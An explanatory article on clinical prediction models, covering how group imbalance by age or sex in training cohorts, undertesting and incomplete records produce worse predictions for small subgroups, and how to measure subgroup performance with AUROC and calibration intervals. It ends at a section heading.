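# Clinical prediction models and age or sex groups that are rare in the training data

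## Clinical prediction models and the patients they learn from

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will later have some outcome, such as a stroke or death after surgery. Doctors use the estimate to help decide whom to test, admit, treat or send home. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) calls models diagnostic if they estimate the chance that a condition is present now, and prognostic if they estimate the chance that an outcome will occur within a stated period. Both kinds are common in ordinary care. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for health technology policy, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, most often to predict how patients already in hospital would fare.

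### From a patient's data to a decision

Every model starts from a training cohort, the patients whose records the developers used to fit it. For each of these patients the developers have a set of predictors (age, blood pressure, a laboratory result) and know whether the outcome occurred. In the traditional form, logistic regression, the model is an equation:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

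The x's are one patient's predictor values. Fitting the model means finding the intercept a, which sets the baseline risk, and the weights b that best reproduce the outcomes across the whole training cohort. Machine-learning methods replace the sum with a more flexible function, but they also fit it to the whole cohort.

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors measure it when they suspect a heart attack. Troponin also varies with age, sex and kidney function, so a single cut-off works better for some patients than for others. In *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2023) built CoDE-ACS, a model for emergency departments that combines the troponin result with twelve other variables, including age, sex, hours since symptoms began, heart rate, blood pressure and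 signs on the electrocardiogram. They fitted it to data from 10,038 patients at ten Scottish hospitals. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 that corresponds to their probability of having a heart attack.

Doudesis and colleagues chose two thresholds for acting on the score. Below 3, a heart attack is unlikely enough for doctors to consider discharge, and at 61 or above it is likely enough to treat as probable. Patients in between have a second blood test. When the researchers applied the model to 10,286 patients from other hospitals, in six countries, 61% scored below 3 and 10% scored 61 or above using only the first blood test. The hospitals did not act on the scores, so these figures measure how well the model sorts patients but not whether patients do better when doctors use it.

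Choosing a threshold is a medical judgement about which mistake is worse. Surgeons who operate on ovarian tumours often choose the more extensive operation once the estimated chance of cancer reaches 10%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this means accepting up to nine women with benign tumours having the more extensive operation for each woman whose cancer it rightly treats. In general, using a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t false alarms per true case, which is 19 at 5% and 1.5 at 40%. When asked about this decision, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

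### Measuring the predictions

The base rate is the share of patients in a group who have the outcome. It was 13% among the 10,286 patients above and 4% in a further American cohort of 1,571. The same score corresponds to a different risk in each group. Among patients who scored 61 or more at their first test, 75.5% in the first group and 61.5% in the American cohort had a heart attack. Yet among patients without a heart attack, false alarms were no more common in the American cohort.

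Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. For example, pairing each of ten patients who have a disease with each of ninety who do not gives 900 pairs. If the patient with the disease has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. CoDE-ACS reached 0.953 at the first blood test.

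Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model gives each of 100 patients a risk of 8%, about eight of them should turn out to have the disease. If twelve do, the model underestimates the risk, and with a treatment threshold of 10%, all 100 go untreated even though their true risk is above the threshold. The AUROC cannot detect this kind of error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged but put even a woman almost certain to have cancer below the threshold for surgery. Researchers have nevertheless tended to report the AUROC alone. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a review of 78 validation studies published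 in 2010, 68% of which did not report calibration.

The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag at a given threshold. Of the 1,299 patients with a heart attack in the CoDE-ACS validation, about 27 scored below 3, a false negative rate of 2.1%. If doctors acted only on scores of 61 or more, they would miss roughly two in five of the patients with a heart attack. Doudesis and colleagues instead use the term for the share of patients labelled low-risk who prove to have a heart attack, a much smaller number with a different denominator.

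All of these measures can be good on average but poor for some patients. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model for deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, that researchers tested in twelve studies. Across all twelve, the ratio of predicted to observed cases was 1.02, almost an exact match. In a new population, though, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 2.72, so the model might predict fewer than half as many cases as occurred, or nearly three times as many.

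### Group imbalance and class imbalance

The same thing can happen inside one hospital, between men and women or between old and young. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a characteristic, here mainly an age band or a sex, and group imbalance means that one subgroup has far fewer patients in the training cohort than another. Writers often run this together with class imbalance, which means that the outcome is much rarer than its absence, whoever the patients are. An invented cohort of 10,000 has both:

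| | Had the outcome | Did not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Men | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |

The columns show the class imbalance, 500 patients with the outcome against 9,500 without, and the rows show the group imbalance, one woman for every nine men. The base rate is 5% in both sexes, so neither imbalance produces the other. A developer who corrected the class imbalance by keeping all 500 patients with the outcome and a random 500 without it would have about 100 women and 900 men. The ratio would still be one to nine, and most of the data on women would be gone.

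Class imbalance by itself is less of a problem than is often thought. Collins and colleagues call it natural and expected, since most patients do not have most diseases, and they warn against altering the data to remove it. Van Calster and colleagues reject the common advice to abandon the AUROC when the outcome is rare. Class imbalance does make plain accuracy misleading. In the table, a model that flags nobody is right 95% of the time.

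Group imbalance makes any overall figure misleading, because the larger group supplies most of it. If a model is right for 95% of the men in the table and 75% of the women, its overall accuracy is 93%. The two imbalances also compound each other. Only 50 of the 1,000 women had the outcome, and those 50 provide most of the cohort's information about risk in women.

### How a cohort becomes lopsided

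Some cohorts are uneven in age and sex because the health system that supplies their data treats an uneven mix of patients. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs the country's largest integrated health system, and its records are often used in prediction research, including for a well-known model of acute kidney injury. *The Veterans Aging Cohort Study (VACS)‐National* (Rentsch, Lo Re and colleagues, 2026) describes data in which women are 7.7% of the 14.9 million veterans treated since 2000, 11.3% of patients active in 2024 and 2025, and 12.8% of those who first came in those two years. The number of women in veterans' care grew by 31% between the fiscal years 2019 and 2024, to almost 687,000, according to *VA Menopause Care* (2026), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress. A model fitted to all the records since 2000 would therefore learn from a population with a smaller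 share of women than the patients it is used on. Veterans under 30 are 5.5% of active patients, and those 70 or over are nearly 38%.

Women make up a small share of this very large archive, but there are still 1.14 million of them. That is ample for common conditions. For an outcome that affects one patient in 1,000, it leaves about 1,100 women with the outcome to learn from, compared with 13,800 men. Doctors notice the imbalance regardless of the number of women. In *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, some clinicians interviewed about a risk score built on veterans' data asked for further validation with more women.

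Other models are developed from research studies, so they learn only from the patients who enrol. *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials* reviewed trials with 1.86 million participants, of whom 38.5% were women. In trials of ischaemic heart disease, the narrowing of the heart's arteries that causes most heart attacks, the median share of women was 24.0%. This is partly because the disease is more common in men. To account for that, reviewers divide women's share of the participants by their share of the people who have the disease, so a trial with 24% women scores 0.6 if women are 40% of patients. Even by this measure, *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023*, a review of 1,079 trials, found women under-represented in trials of coronary heart disease, acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and closely related conditions) and stroke.

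The CoDE-ACS cohorts show how much enrolment alone can change who is in a cohort. The model was trained on consecutive patients from Scottish hospitals, of whom 48% were women, with a median age of 70. The validation studies included only patients who had consented to take part, of whom 35% were women, with a median age of 60. Among validation patients who scored 61 or more, 67.5% of women and 78.5% of men had a heart attack. Doudesis and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects either a true difference between the sexes or selection in the validation cohorts, but they cannot tell from their data which is right. Because almost half of the training cohort were women, the gap is not a product of group imbalance.

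Testing is a third filter. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that is usually fatal if it bursts, and an ultrasound scan can find it in time. Britain offers population screening to men only. *Impact of patient sex on selection for abdominal aortic aneurysm repair* reports that women there account for a fifth of diagnoses, a third of ruptures and a tenth of planned repairs. A Hungarian pilot admitted women to screening only if they or a close relative had a history of aneurysm. *Feasibility and diagnostic validity of abdominal aortic aneurysm screening* reports that 339 people had usable scans, of whom 7 were women. One of the 7 women had an aneurysm, compared with 7 of the 332 men. One case is too few to estimate women's risk, but the entry rule raises the recorded base rate for women, and a model fitted to such data would learn a risk that reflects the rule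 as well as biology.

Missing tests can also lower the predicted risk. If a hospital records untested patients as not having the disease, the label for those patients shows only that they weren't tested. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes this as undertesting becoming ground truth. Suppose 20 women in 1,000 have a condition and doctors test only half of those 20. The records will show 10 cases, and a model fitted to them will predict half the true risk. Collecting more records of the same kind does not correct this.

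Finally, many diseases are more common at certain ages or in one sex. *Sexual Dimorphism in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm* reports that these aneurysms occur mainly in people of 65 and over and are four to five times as frequent in men, so a representative collection of cases will include fewer women than men, and fewer still who are younger women. In the Scottish cohort, three quarters of the patients whose first blood test showed heart injury were 62 or older. Children are the extreme case. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) counted 4,558 children among 489,743 patients in the public imaging datasets that gave enough information on age, which is under 1%. Children have fewer scans than adults, but they account for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US health systems, so most of the shortfall comes from which scans researchers collect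 and release.

A cohort can be representative and still include few women. Collins and colleagues ask developers to train on data that represent the patients the model is intended for, and a cohort with 11% women represents current veterans' care quite accurately.

Being rare in the training data does not by itself lead to worse predictions. In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three language models to assign diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries. Patients aged 18 to 29 made up 7.5% of the data, and those aged 90 and over made up 3.3%. One of the models, GatorTron, missed 77% of the codes that belonged in the younger group's records, compared with 53% overall and 44% for the oldest group. By AUROC, however, the youngest patients had the best result of any age band. Jones and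 colleagues suggest that a group's similarity to the majority may matter more than its size. This would fit, since a patient of 92 has a good deal in common with the many patients in their eighties. If so, counting patients will not be enough to find the groups at risk. Possible remedies, such as separate models, reweighting, resampling and gathering more data, will help some small groups and do little for others, sometimes making predictions worse for patients the model already served well.

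## Why a rare group can receive worse predictions

A model can predict badly for women, or for the young, for several unrelated reasons. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected error into three parts:

expected error = bias + variance + noise

Bias is the part of the error that would remain, on average, if researchers repeated the study many times with new training cohorts. It can arise when the model has no term for the way a group differs. Variance is the part that changes from one cohort to the next because each contains different patients. Noise is the part that even a perfect model would have, because the predictors do not fully determine who has the outcome. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise. These differences can have opposite signs, so two groups may have similar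 errors for different reasons. This calculation assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly do not address errors in the records.

### A pooled model fits the majority

Imagine a training cohort that is 94% men and 6% women. Within it, take all the patients who share one set of measured values: the same age, blood pressure and laboratory result. Among these patients 10% of the men and 13% of the women have the outcome. The pooled model does not include sex, so it must give all of them the same prediction, p. Fitting picks the p with the smallest average penalty over all patients. In logistic regression the penalty is the log loss, which is −ln(p) for a patient who has the outcome and −ln(1 − p) for one who does not. The share of these patients with the outcome is 0.94 × 10% + 0.06 × 13% = 10.18%, so:

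average loss = −0.1018 × ln(p) − 0.8982 × ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 0.1018. The model therefore predicts a risk of 10.18% for everyone, which underestimates the women's risk by 2.82 percentage points and overestimates the men's by 0.18.

Of 10,000 such patients, 9,400 are men, of whom 940 have the outcome, and 600 are women, of whom 78 do. The model predicts about 957 cases among the men, 17 too many, and 61 among the women, 17 too few. These errors cancel, so the predicted total of 1,018 is exactly right and overall calibration looks perfect. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is 12% or more, they treat none of the 600 women, although all of them have a true risk above 12%.

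A cohort ten times as large with the same proportions of men and women would again give a prediction of 10.18%. With equal numbers of men and women, the prediction would be 11.5%, which is 1.5 points wrong for both. Researchers have looked for this pattern in chest X-ray and kidney injury models trained mostly on men, where other causes also contribute to the errors.

The simplest fix is to add sex as a predictor. Logistic regression works with the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are −2.197 for a risk of 10% in men and −1.901 for 13% in women. A coefficient of 0.296 for women accounts for the difference. But a sex term alone adds the same amount for every woman, whatever her other values, and the strength of a predictor's association with the outcome often differs between the sexes. Suppose the risks of 10% and 13% apply to patients with a raised laboratory result, and that the risk with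 a normal result is 5% in both sexes. The sex coefficient would then fall between 0 and 0.296, so the model would overestimate the risk for women with a normal result and still underestimate it for women with a raised one.

An interaction term, which is the product of two predictors, removes both errors:

log-odds = −2.944 + 0.747 × raised + 0.296 × (raised × woman)

Here "raised" and "woman" are 1 if true and 0 if not. With a normal result, everyone has log-odds of −2.944, a probability of 5%. With a raised result, men have log-odds of −2.197, or 10%, and the last term raises women's to −1.901, or 13%. Decision trees and neural networks can form interactions without anyone specifying them if the predictors include sex or something closely related to it, such as height, but they will do so only if it reduces the average loss enough.

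### How overall performance hides the error

In this example, predicting the true risk for each sex lowers the average log loss only from 0.3290 to 0.3288, an improvement of less than 0.1%. A procedure that keeps only changes that improve overall performance can easily discard this correction.

Many developers drop predictors whose effect is not statistically significant. In a cohort with 2,000 patients at these measured values, 120 of them women, the coefficient of 0.296 has a standard error of about 0.28. Developers testing at the usual 5% level would drop it in roughly four out of five such cohorts. They would need about 14,000 such patients for an 80% chance of keeping it.

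Tuning can have the same effect. Developers often add a penalty that pulls all coefficients towards zero and set its strength by comparing the average loss on held-out patients. Those patients are also 94% men, so a strong penalty that makes predictions for men more stable can give the lowest average loss even if it shrinks the modelled difference between the sexes. With neural networks and boosted trees (many small decision trees added one after another), developers usually stop training when the average loss on held-out patients stops falling. This can happen before the model has learned a pattern found in only 6% of patients.

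Models with similar overall performance can differ in how well they predict for particular groups. *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019) reports separate tests of an ensemble of neural networks on 3,089 hospital encounters with male patients and 2,548 with female patients. Networks with better discrimination for men tended to have worse discrimination for women (correlation −0.44). The trade-off between the oldest quarter of adults and the other patients was weaker (−0.18 to −0.37). The sexes were present in similar numbers, so group imbalance did not cause the trade-off between them. Imbalance does make choosing a network riskier, because a small group's results have almost no effect on the average that developers compare.

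Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, looked for such hidden differences in six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from an early-1990s trial of clot-dissolving drugs. Overall, the models performed similarly, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.82 and generally good calibration. An algorithm then searched for subgroups with a mismatch between predicted and observed risk, without the groups being named in advance. Age, female sex, blood pressure and heart failure severity repeatedly appeared in the subgroups it found. The two models that used only age and heart failure severity tended to have the largest errors, as one would expect if missing terms were the cause. Models with 17 predictors had smaller errors, though some were still large enough to matter clinically. Most of the subgroups combined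 three or more characteristics, so adding a single term for sex would not have corrected these errors.

### Few patients make uncertain estimates

Once the model has its own terms for women, the bias is gone, but the women's predictions now depend on a small number of women. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, give a formula for how uncertain a logistic regression's prediction is for any one patient:

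variance of logit(p̂) = x I⁻¹ x′ / n

- p̂ is the predicted risk, and logit(p̂) is its log-odds.
- x is the patient's row of predictor values, with a 1 in front for the intercept, and x′ is the same row written as a column.
- I is the unit information matrix, which measures how much one average patient contributes to estimating the coefficients. To compute it, one multiplies every pair of values in a patient's row, weights the products by p(1 − p), where p is that patient's risk, and averages over all patients.
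- I⁻¹ is the inverse of that matrix. It makes the result large for patients whose combination of values is rare in the cohort.
- n is the number of patients in the training cohort.

A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated log-odds to 1.96 above, where the standard error is the square root of the variance, and both ends are then converted back to risks. The variance is inversely proportional to n, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many patients.

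In the example with 10,000 patients, if sex is the only predictor, the formula for a woman's variance simplifies to 1 / (600 × 0.13 × 0.87), which does not depend on the number of men. Her interval is 10.5% to 15.9%, and a man's is 9.4% to 10.6%. The pooled model without sex gives everyone an interval of 9.6% to 10.8%, which is narrower than the women's interval but does not contain their true risk of 13%. The formula measures only sampling uncertainty and assumes that the model has the right terms.

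Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, express a prediction's variance as an effective sample size, the number of patients with identical predictor values one would have to observe to be equally sure of their risk. In the example it is 600 for a woman and 9,400 for a man. Thomassen and colleagues illustrate this with 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom 28 arrived at the hospital in shock. When they predicted death from age and shock, the effective sample size for the patients in shock was between 22 and 56. Adding shock to a model that had only age slightly raised the effective sample size for most of the other patients but drastically cut it for those in shock. The extra term may bring the predictions for patients in shock closer to the truth, but it makes them less certain. The same is true of a sex term when there are few women, but above some number of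 women their own estimate becomes the better one.

Riley and colleagues apply their formula to a model that predicts foot ulcers within two years in people with diabetes. It has three yes-or-no predictors: reduced feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. About 5.9% of patients develop an ulcer. The usual minimum sample size, which aims for a precise overall risk and little overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the cohort), is 453 patients, 27 of them with an ulcer. At that size, the 95% intervals around predicted risks are 8 percentage points wide on average. Patients with all three risk factors have a predicted risk of 49%, with an interval from 28% to 70%. They are 2.1% of the population, so a cohort of 453 would include about ten of them. Making every interval no wider than 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients, about 20 times as many.

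Whether that precision is needed depends on the treatment threshold. Preventive treatment for foot ulcers starts at a risk of about 6%, and an interval from 28% to 70% lies far above it, so 453 patients may be enough. At a threshold of 20%, the main concern would be patients whose only risk factor is a previous ulcer or amputation, because their risk of 13% is closer to the threshold. Riley and colleagues calculate that an interval 15 percentage points wide for that group requires 1,224 patients.

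**Kidney injury.** Their other example is acute kidney injury in intensive care, with records from 20,413 patients at a Boston hospital. Nine predictors, none of them ethnicity, give a usual minimum of 511 patients. At that size the average interval is 0.17 wide for both White and Asian patients, even though only about 13 of the 511 would be Asian. When the researchers added ethnicity as a predictor, the minimum rose to 795 patients and the intervals were no longer equal:

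| Ethnicity | Patients in the full data | Expected among 795 | Mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14,774 | 575 | 0.13 |
| Unknown | 2,237 | 87 | 0.21 |
| Black | 1,584 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic | 731 | 28 | 0.29 |
| Other | 579 | 23 | 0.32 |
| Asian | 508 | 20 | 0.35 |

The intervals widen steadily as the groups get smaller. The average width over all 795 patients is 0.17, close to the figure for White patients, who are most of the cohort. At a threshold of 10%, the average probability that uncertainty puts a patient on the wrong side is 0.10 for White patients and 0.19 for Asian patients. With all 20,413 patients, the problem largely disappears. The widths are equal across groups when ethnicity is left out, but this does not show that the smaller model is fairer. If patients with the same measured values have different risks in different groups, its predictions will be precise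 but wrong, like those of the pooled model without sex.

This table is by ethnicity. The paper compares men and women in a supplement, but its main text has no figures by sex or age band. The closest comparison to an age split is in the second part of the work, on outcomes that occur over time. There, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) planned a model to predict the return of breast cancer within five years, using data on 220 patients, 26% of them premenopausal. With 920 patients in the training cohort, the expected error in a woman's predicted risk was 3.2 percentage points before the menopause and 2.7 after it. The probability that her predicted risk fell on the wrong side of a 20% threshold was 0.059 before and 0.030 after. Riley and colleagues consider these differences small. A group that makes up a quarter of the cohort evidently loses much less accuracy than one that makes up a fortieth.

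Flexible methods need more data. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) simulated models that predict complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. With 456 patients, the average 95% interval was 0.25 wide for logistic regression, 0.52 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with deep trees, and 0.88 for gradient boosting. For a random forest with shallow trees, the interval was only 0.21 wide, but the average error was 9.0 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for logistic regression. Its predictions stayed too close to the average risk, so it had low variance and high bias. Riley and colleagues add that stable predictions for individuals and subgroups may need the largest samples.

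High variance also causes models of similar overall quality to give the same patient different risk estimates. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) proposes using this disagreement to decide which subgroups need further validation. Its estimates were less certain for smaller combinations of cardiac diagnoses, so the check is least reliable for groups with the least data. Its author also warns that disagreement alone does not show that a model is biased.

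### Causes that more patients would not cure

Collecting more patients of the same kind reduces variance and leaves the other sources of error where they were. One can see this on a learning curve, a plot of error against the size of the training cohort. Chen and colleagues found that such curves fit the form:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of patients, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Each group has its own curve. If two curves converge as n grows, the smaller group mainly lacked data. If they level off at different heights, the gap has another cause. Rolf and colleagues later proposed a version of the formula that also counts patients from other groups.

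Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more training data outside medicine. When they used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 in false positive rates would remain. In another task, predicting book ratings from reviews, they thought that more data on the less represented sex might close the gap completely.

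Changing the mix of patients is not always enough either. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, researchers trained random forests for heart failure on four versions of the data: imbalanced by sex, balanced, women only and men only. They combined each version with four sets of predictors. The false positive rate was significantly higher for men in 13 of the 16 experiments, and the models generally predicted too many cases in men and too few in women. At least some of that gap must come from something other than the share of women in the training data.

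**Outcomes can be recorded less completely in one group.** The outcome in a training cohort is usually what a clinician wrote in the record. *Bias in medical AI* notes that a diagnosis often reflects one clinician's subjective decision. A condition can also show up in test results without anyone entering a diagnosis. In *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), gradient-boosting models trained on recorded diagnoses found about a quarter fewer of the unrecorded cases than models trained on laboratory tests from study enrolment. Some of these omissions may have been reasonable, because a doctor can decide that a borderline value doesn't need a diagnosis.

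If the records miss the same share of cases in every group, the model underestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion. If they miss a larger share in women, the model underestimates women's risk more, and no one can detect this from the records alone. In the earlier example, suppose the hospital fails to record three of every thirteen cases among women. The recorded rate for women is then 10%, the same as for men. The pooled model predicts 10% for everyone and looks perfectly calibrated in both sexes, although women's true risk is 13%.

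The error can be detected only by comparing predictions with a measurement that does not depend on a doctor's decision to test, such as a screening study or a blood test that every participant has. The usual measure is the ratio of observed to expected cases, which is 1 when predictions are right on average and above 1 when the model underestimates risk. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) covers patients who are diagnosed late because doctors test them less often. In simulations, the ratio in the underdiagnosed group was 1.34 for an uncorrected model and 1.02 after the researchers adjusted for the delay. When they predicted chronic kidney disease in patients without diabetes, the adjustment moved the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. The method predicts how often patients would be diagnosed if doctors found their disease at the same rate as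 in a reference group, so the result depends on the choice of that group and the assumptions about the delay.

Incomplete records also make it harder to correct a pooled model. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of the positive patients in one group as negative, trained image classifiers on the altered labels, and tested them on correct ones. Where the models could not easily tell the groups apart, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. Where the groups were easy to distinguish, the mislabelled group did worse. An interaction term for sex can cause the same problem. It corrects women's predictions if their outcomes are completely recorded, but if doctors have missed cases in women, it carries those omissions into the predictions.

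**Missing tests.** Counting untested patients as healthy lowers the recorded risk of an undertested group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) covers when this also makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another, and gives cardiac testing of women as an example of unequal testing. If two groups have the same mix of predictor values and the same risk at each value, no gap in ranking accuracy appears, because the model can't distinguish the groups and is equally wrong about both. For an idealised case in which only the mix differs, Chang and colleagues prove that undertesting the lower-risk group leaves no gap, but undertesting the higher-risk group can create one. A gap can also appear when the same predictor values carry different risks in the two groups, as they may for heart attacks, which can present differently in women and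 men.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so equal AUROCs in men and women do not rule out undertesting. A better check is to compare how often doctors tested men and women with similar measured risk. A higher share of positive results among the tested women may also indicate undertesting, since doctors may have tested only the women who worried them most. But it would also occur if women had a higher risk, so this comparison should also be between similar patients. If doctors rely on the model's low predictions for women, they test even fewer women, and the next training cohort contains even fewer recorded cases among them.

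Missing tests also leave gaps in the predictor data, which developers often fill with a typical value. A woman whose troponin nobody measured may then have a similar input value to a woman whose troponin was normal. One can check for this by comparing how often each predictor is missing in men and in women.

A model fitted to ordinary records predicts what happens to patients under the care they received, which can differ between groups. Suppose that the women in the example have an untreated risk of 13%, and that doctors give 40% of them a drug that halves their risk but give it to none of the men. The observed rate among women is then 13% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 10.4%. A model that correctly predicts their untreated risk will seem to overestimate it when compared with these records. A model trained on the records will give an untreated woman a risk of about 10.4%, which is too low, and doctors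 who use it to decide who gets the drug may withhold it from women who need it.

The mismatch between predicted and observed risk is concentrated among treated patients. Checking predictions only in untreated patients could mislead, since doctors may have left them untreated because they were healthier. Neher and Wolfson instead estimate what each patient's outcome would have been without the treatment, using one model for the outcome and another for who receives treatment. The estimate is right on average if either model is correct, but only if the data include every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. That is hard to guarantee in hospital records, but more plausible in their heart attack data, where patients were randomly assigned to one of two clot-dissolving drugs.

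In some groups the outcome is harder to predict because the available predictors are less informative about it. Chen and colleagues predicted death in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they were only 3.4% of the cohort, while White patients were 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates, although they died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%). As the training set grew, some of the gaps between groups narrowed and others did not.

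A higher error rate does not necessarily mean a worse model. In the example with men at 10% and women at 13%, a model that gave everyone their exact risk would still have a mean squared error of 0.090 for men and 0.113 for women, because an outcome with a risk of 13% is less predictable than one with a risk of 10%. A group's results should therefore be compared with the best achievable for that group, which is hard to estimate. If the learning curve has flattened at a high error but calibration in the group is good, this suggests that the model already predicts about as well as its predictors allow.

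Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can equalise their errors only by using additional information or by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictions. Adding error for the better-served group is called levelling down. The alternative is to measure something new about the patients whom the model predicts poorly, starting where the gaps in error are largest. Among the cancer patients in the intensive care data, error rates ranged from 12% in the best-predicted ethnic group to 30% in the worst.

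## How to measure a model's performance in a small subgroup

To find out whether a model predicts worse for women or for young patients, researchers test it on a validation sample of patients who were not in the training cohort and calculate its performance in each group separately. A group with few patients in the training cohort usually has few in the validation sample too, so chance has a large effect on the performance measured for that group.

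### The steps of a subgroup analysis

Researchers should name the groups before they see any results, because anyone who divides patients in enough ways will find a group with poor results by chance. If a model works equally well in ten separate groups and researchers test each at the usual 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Naming the groups early also lets researchers check whether each is large enough to study. Suppose a validation sample has 200 women, 20 of whom have the outcome. If 30 of the women are under 50, only about three of them will have the outcome at that rate, which is too few to learn much about the model's performance in young women.

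For each group, the researchers then calculate:

- the AUROC, using only pairs of patients within the group
- the ratio of observed to expected cases, where the expected number is the sum of the group's predicted risks
- the false negative rate at the threshold doctors will actually use

They can calculate net benefit, which weighs true cases found against false alarms, by group in the same way. Each figure needs a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. Only then do the researchers compare the groups. In the invented sample, the results might be:

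| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (with the outcome) | 200 (20) | 3,000 (300) |
| AUROC | 0.80 (0.68 to 0.92) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |
| Observed / expected cases | 20 / 16 = 1.25 (0.82 to 1.89) | 300 / 300 = 1.00 (0.90 to 1.11) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 20 = 25% (11% to 47%) | 75 of 300 = 25% (20% to 30%) |

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) gives the formula for the ratio's interval. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √((1 − base rate) / cases), which is 0.21 for the women and 0.05 for the men. The model predicted a fifth too few cases among the women, but the interval includes both as many cases as predicted and nearly twice as many.

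The false negative rate can differ between age groups that look similar on other measures. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that sorts emergency patients in Germany by urgency. The model missed 22% of the most urgent cases among children, compared with 14% among all patients, and 60% of the next most urgent cases, compared with 47%. However, a manual check found that about 30% of the recorded urgency categories were wrong, so some of the apparent misses may be errors in the records.

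Many studies also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged patients who have the outcome as the threshold changes. Random guessing scores about the group's base rate, so a lower value in one group may only mean that the outcome is rarer there. In an American intensive care dataset, Roller and colleagues found a value of 0.45 for Black patients and 0.61 overall when predicting death. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.86 and 0.89. The death rate was 9% for Black patients and 13% overall, which explains at least part of the larger gap in the precision-recall values.

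### How wide the interval for an AUROC is

Hanley and McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982:

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀) )

- A is the AUROC.
- n₁ is the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ the number without it.
- Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the chance that two random patients with the outcome both score higher than one random patient without it.
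- Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the chance that one random patient with the outcome scores higher than two random patients without it.

The formula needs Q₁ and Q₂ because the pairs behind an AUROC share patients. The women in the example form 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs, which sounds like plenty, but each woman with the outcome appears in 180 of them. With an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so for the women:

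SE = √( [0.16 + 19 × 0.0267 + 179 × 0.0711] / 3,600 ) = √(13.40 / 3,600) = 0.061

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.80, from 0.68 to 0.92. For the men, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.016 and an interval from 0.77 to 0.83.

The small number of women with the outcome limits the precision. Increasing the number of women without it from 180 to 1,800 leaves the interval almost unchanged, but with 200 cases among 2,000 women, the interval would run from 0.76 to 0.84. The bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. A computer repeatedly draws patients at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculates the AUROC each time. This does not add information, so the interval is still wide when there are few cases.

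### Why a missing significant difference does not show equal performance

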